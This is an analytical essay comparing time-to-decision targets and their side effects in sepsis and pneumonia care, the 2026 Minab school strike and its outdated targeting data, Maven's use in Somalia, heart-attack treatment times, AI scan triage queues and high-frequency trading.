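Much of the dispute is about patients who might have sepsis but are not in shock (failing circulation). The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that writes treatment guidelines, recommended in 2016 that doctors give antibiotics within an hour whether or not a patient was in shock. The Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to endorse those guidelines, partly because it feared doctors would treat many people without bacterial infections. In 2021 the campaign kept the one-hour goal for patients with possible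 shock or a high likelihood of sepsis, and allowed up to three hours for the rest so that doctors could investigate first. This resembles Rastogi and colleagues' proposal to give reviewers more time for uncertain cases, except that a doctor, not the software, decides which cases are uncertain.

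## Old data and bypassed warnings in the Minab school strike

Doctors who take up to three hours to assess possible sepsis can order fresh tests in that time, but the American officers who approved a strike on a naval compound in Minab, in southern Iran, relied on information that was years out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls next to the compound and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible and that old targeting data might have led to the mistake.

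Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, by the legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), gives at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. In a 13 July letter on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. O'Connor put the total at 156 in November. State media counted about 48 more children than the other sources that counted them, but fewer adults than Woodcock and Dorsey's figure for staff alone, so incomplete counts don't fully explain the gap.

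### From naval building to school

In satellite images from 2013, the building stands inside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone who compared the images could have suspected, about nine years before the strike, that the building was no longer part of the base.

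An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. This account comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. Government auditors criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

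The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A recent review date would therefore not have guaranteed that the evidence was recent.

The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence and the play area had appeared, so its age alone can't explain the mistake. Staff may not have examined the picture closely, or may have seen what the database entry led them to expect. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, adds that reviewers who didn't compare newer images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the whole area was military.

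### The warnings before the strike

CNN reported on 7 July that the military's databases had carried warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. According to Cohen, two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

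*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN's story for the state news agency Xinhua, gives more detail. It was clear in both MIDB and MARS that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. But Pentagon leaders kept pressing for targets, so analysts started with those that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, many lower-priority entries were still out of date, including the one for the site in Minab. An image from December 2025 apparently showed people playing in the school's yard.

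This order of work made some sense because a launcher can move within the hour, which makes old information about it useless, and can kill American troops if it survives. But a strike on a launcher that has moved will often hit empty ground, while a strike on a converted building hits whoever uses it now. Commanders could also have postponed an attack on a building until somebody had checked it. Waiting might have given the sailors next door time to leave, which would have been a military disadvantage. Still, the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the officers had more time to decide than a ship's crew with a missile approaching.

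The timing also matters legally. The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and an attacker that set its own deadline can't easily claim that a check was infeasible for lack of time. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

According to CNN's sources, senior officers chose to go ahead despite the warnings, unlike tired clinicians who close hospital pop-ups within seconds without reading them. But the warnings were about the age of the information, and Cohen doesn't report that any commander knew the building was a school. It is also unclear how many entries on the target list carried a warning. If nearly all of them did, commanders could have learned from the warnings that the list as a whole was risky, but not which targets to check first.

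Other checks could have caught the error. Albergotti reports that human reviewers normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Commanders can also request target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether anyone carried out either check for Minab.

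Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the country's working week. According to Newswav, at least six precise strikes hit the naval compound, and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly. The missile seems to have hit the location its planners chose, so a more accurate weapon would not have saved the children.

### Why a faster decision doesn't make evidence fresher

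The age of the evidence at the moment of a strike is its age when someone nominates the target plus the time from nomination to strike. If an organisation measures latency from nomination, its figures leave out how old the evidence already was.

For a moving target, this makes little difference, because lower latency does mean fresher evidence. In the earlier hypothetical, a drone filmed a truck 16 minutes before a gun fired at it. If the unit had taken three minutes instead of 12 to go from flagging the truck to firing, the evidence would have been seven minutes old, and the truck would have had less than half as long to drive away.

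Suppose that planners nominate a building using a seven-year-old image, which is about 61,000 hours old. If they cut the time from nomination to strike from 48 hours to one, latency falls by 98%, but the image's age at the moment of the strike falls by less than 0.1%. The planners know hardly any more about who is in the building.

Re-checking a building provides much more recent evidence, but an officer who sees only latency figures will notice only the delay. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 fixed targets, its information on each is ten years old, and 1% of such buildings change use every year. About 95 of them will have changed use by the time of the strike, though not all to something civilian. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each target, the whole list takes 250 hours of work, or five hours for a team of 50.

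These numbers are invented, and checking every entry on a real list might take far longer, but software could also reduce the work. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automated comparison of target lists with public services such as Google Maps, with people examining any anomalies. If such a tool flagged 150 of the 1,000 buildings, 50 analysts could check those in 45 minutes. According to Albergotti, Reuters located the school in Iranian business listings, so it was not hard to find. Faster software could therefore have made the target list safer if planners had used it to check old entries and not only to process more of them.

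### The dispute over the cause

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI, partly because the Maven Smart System used Anthropic's Claude model. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that people were at fault. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance, and probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Human analysts failed to spot the changes in the images or to add the school to the database. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not buildings it has already identified. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

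This view has good support. The entry went out of date before Maven existed, and some of the military's target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times. The military also hit the wrong buildings before it used language models. Lawfare lists earlier American strikes that killed civilians by mistake, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people.

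Albergotti goes further and writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than human analysts. That is plausible for a system told to compare recent images or search the web, but one that took its targets from MIDB and treated the entries as correct would have repeated the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that if AI just copies what the military does now, it can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. He said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

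Others blame the speed of the process. CNN's sources say that pressure to produce targets left old entries unrevised and led commanders to bypass the warnings. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The claim about AI has the least public detail behind it, since he doesn't say which output anyone relied on. A commander who never looked at an AI recommendation might still have felt pressure from an operation that software had made faster, but this is an inference. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the pseudonymous commentator dolos writes that Maven and Claude may have helped make the rush to 1,000 targets possible, but that the military probably approved this target in the old-fashioned way.

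Retired General Jack Shanahan, who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, points to neglect. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A shortage of analysts would make any deadline more dangerous, because there would be fewer people to update the same number of entries.

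These explanations are compatible. Most likely, an old mistake stayed in a poorly maintained database, and haste then removed the best remaining chance to correct it. The first part is well supported, because satellite images show the changes to the building and several news organisations have reported that the data was outdated. The evidence for the second part comes mainly from CNN's anonymous sources. There is not yet enough public evidence to say whether AI contributed.

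The military's records could answer several of the open questions.

| Question | Public evidence | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did software propose the building as a target? | Former officials think it came from an old list | The entry's origin and its history in Maven |
| Did the deadline lead commanders to bypass the warnings? | CNN's sources say it did | Orders and messages from the weeks before the war |
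| Were the warnings specific enough to be useful? | Unknown | The number of targets with and without a warning |
| Did anyone vet the intelligence or compare images? | Unclear, according to The Decoder | Vetting requests and logs of the images staff opened |

The Pentagon gave the investigation into the strike to a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region. Central Command received the findings in April, but an official told CNN that the command needed to examine the matter further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

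The military also skipped part of its usual post-strike assessment. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages, which cover basic questions such as whether the missile hit its intended target. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, though his sources said it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned from their interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use it to avoid similar mistakes.

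### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

A single strike can't show whether AI-assisted targeting has made civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi (2026) examines a longer campaign in Somalia, where US forces had carried out raids and drone strikes for more than a decade before Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, he compares civilian harm before and after that date and finds that it increased. In the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, he argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

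The comparison is a reasonable answer to anyone who says AI has already been shown to protect civilians. But it can't establish that AI caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, for example, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. More strikes would probably have led to more civilian deaths even without the software.

Suppose 40 strikes killed 10 civilians before the change and 120 strikes killed 24 afterwards. Deaths more than doubled, but deaths per strike fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Even the rate per strike can mislead, since it may rise when commanders begin attacking targets in towns or when local journalists get better at finding victims.

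A fairer test would compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, in the same period and under the same rules. Outsiders can't do this because the number of Maven-assisted strikes is classified. If Maven assisted 30 of the 120 strikes in the example, those 30 could account for all 24 deaths or none of them. The military may not be able to make the comparison either. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Iraq and Syria can't easily serve as a comparison group, since Maven reached them in the same month.

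The Somalia analysis also doesn't directly test the effect of speed. The early software searched drone footage for people and vehicles, and it could have affected civilians by finding more targets, misidentifying them or shortening decisions. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to know how long each decision took and what the software contributed to it.

Shabibi also describes a strike based on fresh evidence. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that didn't establish who was in it. The US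 military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

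## Medical targets for time to treatment

Hospitals provide better evidence than military campaigns on whether faster decisions lead to better results. They record when patients arrived, when treatment began and who died, so researchers can compare these records before and after a time target changed. The results differ between pneumonia, heart attacks and AI-sorted scans, partly because doctors can't always check their first suspicion before acting on it.

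### The four-hour pneumonia rule

In 2004 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the main US public health insurance programmes, cut the time limit for a pneumonia patient's first antibiotic from eight hours after arrival to four. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, calls the cut inexplicable. According to *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009), a hospital's score was the share of adults discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia who had received an antibiotic within four hours of arrival. Nearly all US hospitals reported their scores publicly, and some insurers tied payments to them.

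Time to treatment was measured from arrival, but the score included only patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, which nobody knows when a patient arrives. Suppose 100 people arrive with a bad cough and 30 of them have pneumonia. Doctors can recognise 20 of the 30 within four hours. The other 10 look just like 30 patients who have heart failure or bronchitis. A hospital that waits for a diagnosis scores 67%, while one that gives antibiotics to all 60 possible cases scores 100%. Its 30 unnecessary treatments don't lower its score, because patients with a different final diagnosis are left out of the calculation.

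Mark Metersky, a lung specialist at the University of Connecticut, told HCPLive, a medical news site, that doctors aiming for a score of 100% might have to give antibiotics before they had a firm diagnosis. His team reviewed the charts of 86 Medicare patients with pneumonia and found that 19 of them (22%) could reasonably have left a doctor unsure of the diagnosis when they arrived. A hospital with similar patients that always waited for a clear diagnosis might score only 78%, and would look worse than one that gave antibiotics before the diagnosis was clear.

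*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in the first half of 2003, before a national guideline recommended giving antibiotics within four hours, with those admitted in the first half of 2005. The share who received antibiotics within that limit rose from 54% to 66%, but the share whose final diagnosis was still pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Patients also received more antibiotics on average, and mortality did not change significantly.

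Those percentages imply that confirmed cases rose from about 151 to 188, while wrong diagnoses rose from 48 to 131. Doctors may have caught some pneumonia they would have missed before, or more people may have fallen ill in 2005. Either way, the hospital added more than two wrong diagnoses for each extra correct one. Its staff did get better at taking blood cultures before giving antibiotics, which helps doctors identify the bacteria. They did this in 70% of cases, up from 47%.

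Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, found that diagnosis became less accurate and treatment little faster after the time limit for the first antibiotic fell from eight hours to four. They studied 548 patients at a community hospital in the six months before and the six months after the change. The odds that a patient met standard criteria for pneumonia on admission fell by 39%. The discharging doctor agreed with the emergency doctor's diagnosis in 67% of cases, down from 75%. The average time to the first antibiotic fell only from 167 minutes to 158, a difference that could easily be chance. The average was already well under four hours, so the new limit put pressure on doctors mainly in the slow cases. Those probably included many patients with unclear symptoms, whom a hurried doctor is most likely to misdiagnose.

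National data do not show the same harm. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* covers 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting began and 11% afterwards, and prescribed antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. If diagnostic accuracy had fallen nationwide as much as it did in Kanwar and colleagues' study, with the number of correct diagnoses unchanged, the 10% would have risen to about 13%. High-scoring hospitals differed mainly in that all their patients saw a doctor sooner, including those with no lung problem, which is the kind of improvement the rule was meant to produce.

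The national survey didn't record whether each diagnosis was right, so an increase in wrong diagnoses could have gone unnoticed if doctors missed more real cases at the same time. It also couldn't identify the hospitals whose income depended on the score. An earlier study of hospitals in a pay-for-performance scheme had found that those with better timing scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure or asthma, who didn't need them. The rule probably caused misdiagnosis at some hospitals, perhaps mostly those whose income depended on the score, but there is little sign that it did so nationally.

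### How the rule changed

Wachter and colleagues (2008), in *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia*, called the four-hour rule a flawed measure because it pressed doctors to treat while they were still unsure. *Thoughts on the 4 hour rule and other core measures* (2008), a doctor's blog post, relays lessons Wachter drew from the rule. One is that a study used as evidence for such a rule can show that patients known to have pneumonia benefit from early antibiotics, but it leaves out patients who only seemed to have pneumonia, and emergency doctors have to treat both groups. Wachter also suggested treating all scores within a band, such as 80% to 100%, as equally good. A hospital with Metersky's patients could then nearly reach the top band without guessing at diagnoses.

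Health authorities had already begun to relax the four-hour limit. In April 2007 the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of US healthcare, replaced it with a six-hour limit and excluded cases of "diagnostic uncertainty" from the score. The exclusion removed time pressure where it was most likely to do harm, though a hospital could also have excused a slow case by calling it uncertain. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the fixed limit from its guideline and asked only that patients receive the first dose in the emergency department. CMS removed the six-hour measure too, in its rules for fiscal year 2012, according to the Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*.

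Doctors misdiagnose pneumonia even without the deadline. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* reports that 12% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals had an inappropriate diagnosis. This figure isn't comparable with Kanwar and colleagues' 41%, because the two studies defined a wrong diagnosis differently.

### Door-to-balloon time

In one of the most dangerous kinds of heart attack, a clot completely blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. Doctors thread a thin tube to the blockage and inflate a small balloon to reopen the artery. Door-to-balloon time is the time from the patient's arrival to the balloon's inflation, and guidelines set a target of 90 minutes.

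Menees and colleagues (2013) studied a period in which US hospitals cut the median door-to-balloon time from 83 minutes to 67. The share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for their recorded risks, stayed between 4.7% and 5.0%. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a recent review, calls this result a paradox, because shorter times clearly benefit individual patients.

Nallamothu and colleagues (2015) found that within hospitals, patients treated sooner were less likely to die than those who waited longer, even though overall mortality had not fallen. They attributed this discrepancy to a change in the kind of patients who received the procedure.

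For example, suppose a hospital treats 900 ordinary patients, of whom 3% die, and 100 very sick ones, of whom 20% die. Total mortality is 4.7%. Faster treatment then cuts the risk of death by a tenth in both groups, to 2.7% and 18%. If 130 of the next 1,000 patients are very sick, total mortality is still 4.7%, even though every patient has a better chance of survival than they would have had under the old system. Menees and colleagues' adjustment would miss any such change in the mix of patients that the records didn't capture.

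Polish data partly support the explanation. *Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities* covers a registry of 132,715 heart attack patients from 2006 to 2013. Delays fell, while patients became older and more of them had diabetes, obesity and weak hearts. But the share in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood, stayed about the same, and fewer patients had suffered a cardiac arrest before reaching hospital.

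Another explanation is that measurement starts too late. The heart muscle begins to die when the artery closes, often hours before the patient reaches the hospital. In *Health Care Quality Improvement for ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a set of hospital improvements cut the median door-to-balloon time from 85 minutes to 78, but the median time from first symptoms to treatment stayed at about 213 minutes. Mortality was 2.9% both before and after. Even if the total delay had fallen by the full seven minutes, it would have been only about 3% shorter. A campaign that persuaded people to call an ambulance half an hour sooner could do more good without changing the door-to-balloon time.

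Comparisons of individual patients also have a weakness, because patients treated sooner may differ in other ways from those treated later. *The Association between Door-to-Balloon Time of Less Than 60 Minutes and Prognosis* reports lower 30-day mortality among patients whose arteries doctors opened within an hour. As with quickly confirmed sepsis alerts, some of the apparent benefit of speed probably comes from such differences. Given the strong biological case, quicker treatment almost certainly helps, but by less than these comparisons suggest.

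Hospitals can also raise the share of patients treated within the target time without treating the typical patient any sooner. In *The impact of door-to-electrocardiogram time on door-to-balloon time*, a study of 202 patients, a quality programme raised that share from 77% to 91%, while the median time went from 64 minutes to 65. The programme seems to have sped up the slowest cases, which may well have been the best place to start. But a hospital that cut every patient's time from 80 minutes to 60 would not have raised its share at all, because 80 minutes was already within the target.

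### False activations

Meeting the 90-minute target depends heavily on how soon someone calls in the treatment team. *The Irreversible March of Time* puts the chance of meeting it at 89% if the call goes out within 20 minutes of arrival, and at 28% if it goes out later. This encourages emergency doctors to call the team based on the first heart tracing, before they have ruled out other causes. Larson and colleagues reported in 2007 that 14% of 1,335 patients who had an angiogram for a suspected heart attack of this kind had no blocked artery that could explain their symptoms. That figure doesn't show how many of the false alarms were due to time pressure, because some heart tracings would mislead a doctor who wasn't rushed.

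Doctors take an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries, before they inflate the balloon, and they stop if there is no blockage. The patient has then had an unnecessary invasive test and may have waited longer for the right treatment, and the team may have lost sleep. The pneumonia rule, by contrast, measured the time until the patient received an antibiotic, so a doctor in a hurry could skip the chest X-ray and still meet the target.

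### AI triage of scans

AI triage software is meant to save time before a radiologist looks at a scan. It checks each new scan for an urgent condition, such as a blocked artery in the brain, then alerts doctors or moves the scan up the queue. A radiologist still makes the diagnosis, so the software can speed up care without shortening anyone's review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first product of this kind, made by Viz.ai, in February 2018. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) requires developers to show that their software provides "effective triage", using an appropriate measure of clinical effectiveness. The only example it gives is a shorter time to review the prioritised images. According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from a professional society for regulatory staff,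 developers mainly test the software's accuracy on its own and how quickly it sends a notification. A fast notification doesn't help the patient if the radiologist is slow to open the scan.

The FDA also lists the risk that alerts will push other patients' scans down the queue, and expects developers to address it through testing and labelling. By November 2025 it had cleared more than 87 triage products. In October 2025, a manufacturer asked the agency to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including triage software, from the usual review before sale, subject to added controls. The American College of Radiology suggested in its comments on the request that accreditation could provide further safeguards.

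Moving one scan forward doesn't give the radiologist any more time, so other scans have to wait longer. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, a team of FDA researchers, modelled this effect with queueing theory. In their simplest case, one radiologist interrupts the current scan whenever the software flags a new one. Let *T* be the average reading time, *ρ* the share of time the radiologist is busy, and *ρ*₊ the share spent on flagged scans. With random arrivals and reading times, the average waits are:

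- Without the software: *Tρ*/(1 − *ρ*)
- Flagged scans: *Tρ*₊/(1 − *ρ*₊)
- Unflagged scans: *T*/((1 − *ρ*₊)(1 − *ρ*)) − *T*

Suppose a scan takes 10 minutes to read, 10% of patients have the disease, and the software flags 95% of those patients and 11% of the others. It then flags about 19% of all scans.

| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without the software | Wait for flagged scans | Wait for unflagged scans |
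|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 2 minutes | 235 minutes |

When the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the software cuts the average wait for patients with the disease from 40 minutes to about 4. The 95% of these patients whom the software detects wait 2 minutes, and the 5% it misses wait 49. The missed patients wait 9 minutes longer than they would without the software, or 45 minutes longer if the radiologist is busy 95% of the time. A hospital that publishes only the average will report a reduction of 36 minutes and won't know that some patients with the disease are waiting longer.

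The extra wait is harmless for most unflagged patients, because nothing is urgently wrong with them, but it is serious for those who have a different emergency. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), also from the FDA, simulated a queue of brain scans from patients with a blocked artery or one of two kinds of bleeding. The simulated hospital had software for the blocked artery and for bleeding under the brain's outer covering, but not for subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain itself. Patients with the first two conditions waited less, while those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited much longer, although the researchers had ranked it as the more urgent kind of bleeding.

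Oddly, patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage also began to save time in the simulation when the researchers made the bleeding software less strict, so that it raised more false alarms. The software was meant to detect a different kind of bleeding, but both kinds show up on the same type of scan, and it was moving these patients forward by mistake. Mastrianni and colleagues assumed a single radiologist, which makes both the savings and the delays as large as they could be. No hospital has yet confirmed the predictions for several programs running together.

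### When triage saves time in practice

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, tested the simpler model against records from an academic medical centre that had introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47. At night and on weekends, it went from 45 minutes to 42, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had predicted savings of 30 minutes and 2 minutes, fairly close to the actual results.

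The length of the queue explains the difference. A scan arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, when flagged patients had fewer people to overtake. According to the model, a fourth radiologist in working hours would have almost eliminated the software's benefit, because there would have been hardly any queue to jump. Extra staff would also have helped the patients the software missed. But radiologists are expensive, and a hospital that can't hire another may still be right to buy the software.

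This also helps explain why other studies disagree. Thompson and colleagues cite one study in which reports on lung clots came 12 minutes sooner and another in which they came 7 minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference. For clots found by chance on scans ordered for another reason, one hospital cut the median time to a report from more than five days to about two and a half hours. Those scans had been in a routine queue, so there was a lot of time to save. Another hospital found no significant change for the same kind of clot.

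Thompson and colleagues had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 scans, nearly a third, because the report was logged as finished before the scan. Staff had entered the scan times by hand, sometimes late. The period with the software also included the pandemic, which could itself have changed turnaround times.

Thompson and colleagues didn't measure the delay for other patients in the queue, but it was probably tiny. Lung clots appeared in about 0.3% of the examinations these radiologists read, and the software would have flagged about one examination in 200. Moving so few forward by 22 minutes would delay each of the others by less than 15 seconds on average. Triage does the most harm to other patients when the software flags a large share of the queue, as it did in the brain-scan simulation.

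### Minutes saved in stroke care

The best trial evidence concerns strokes caused by a blocked large artery, which doctors treat by pulling the clot out through a tube. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) reports a trial of software that looked for these blockages and alerted the whole stroke team on their phones. Four stroke centres in the Houston area switched it on at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 4 to 18), from a median of 100. Nearly all the reduction came after the scan began, as one would expect if the software was responsible.

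Patients were not clearly better off three months later. The odds of living independently were 1.3 times as high with the software, but the confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0, so the result is compatible with serious harm or a large benefit. Thompson and colleagues' 2023 paper cites an estimate that for every 15 minutes saved, about 4 in 100 stroke patients end up less disabled. At that rate, saving eleven minutes would help about three of the 103 patients treated after the software was turned on. Reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points would take roughly 4,000 patients in each group, far more than this trial had.

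It is reasonable to believe the 11 minutes saved helped patients, because other research has established the link between delay and disability in stroke. But the trial counted only patients who had the procedure. It didn't measure how often the alerts called a team away unnecessarily, or what happened to other patients in the meantime.

Newer studies have added more evidence on speed than on outcomes. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* that Viz.ai's product shortened the time to treatment at a stroke centre that treated 84 patients before introducing it and 138 afterwards. One of the researchers works for Viz.ai. Because patients weren't randomly assigned, the study can't separate the software's effect from other changes at the hospital between 2018 and 2022. Ebirim, Le and colleagues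 (2025) examined how far the time saved depends on the care team's engagement with the software. Engagement probably matters a good deal, as it does for sepsis alerts.

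## Trading at speeds that rule out human review

A stroke patient benefits from being treated 11 minutes sooner, however quickly other hospitals treat their patients. In electronic trading, a firm that reacts to news in 10 microseconds may earn nothing if a rival reacts in five. Nobody can review individual orders at that pace, so software makes the decisions, and people oversee it by setting limits in advance, watching for alerts and intervening when something goes wrong. Trading is therefore an example of human oversight without review of each decision. Because it is automation rather than decision support, it provides no evidence of how well people check recommendations.

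### Why being first pays

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share, and earns the small gap between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose it is offering to sell at £10.00 when news raises the share's value to £10.05. The first buyer to reach the exchange gains 5p a share, unless the market maker cancels the offer first. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so even if every firm sees the news at the same moment, only the firm whose message is processed first benefits.

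This gives firms a reason to keep buying speed even when it makes them all poorer. Suppose two equally fast firms share opportunities worth £10 million a year, so each earns £5 million. If one spends £3 million on faster equipment and wins every race, it keeps £7 million and its rival gets nothing. The rival is better off spending £3 million too, and then they split the £10 million equally again and each keeps £2 million. Both now have lower latency and £3 million less, but a firm that went back to slower equipment alone would earn nothing.

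*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two investments that track the same index of US shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one price moves, the other briefly lags behind, and a fast trader can profit from the difference. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to win, but the typical profit from each opportunity hardly changed. Spending on speed included a privately built $300 million cable, which opened in 2010 and shortened the round trip for data between the two cities by about three milliseconds (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*).

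### What the race costs investors

Ordinary exchange data include orders that succeeded but not those that arrived too late, so researchers couldn't see who lost a race to trade or cancel. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts, for about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015.

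Traders raced each other for shares in each of the 100 largest companies an average of 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a light, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Messages arriving at random would have produced only a few such bursts a day, so the races were not coincidences.

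The average race was worth about £2, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 0.005% of the value they trade, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. Market makers have to charge everyone slightly more to cover losses on their outdated offers. The researchers calculate that trading immediately would cost 17% less without the races. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets, but they extrapolated that figure from one exchange, using data that are now 11 years old.

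Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to buy and sell. They have a good case for automation as a whole, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human traders to electronic markets clearly reduced trading costs, including spreads. But most of the fall appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over millionths of a second. Investors may therefore have gained a great deal from electronic trading but little or nothing from the most recent increases in speed. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because market rules also changed in those years.

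### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight normally accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), old software that Knight had left on its servers caused the mistaken trades.

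Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but didn't delete it. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router. This left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete, but the programmers didn't retest it.

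In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

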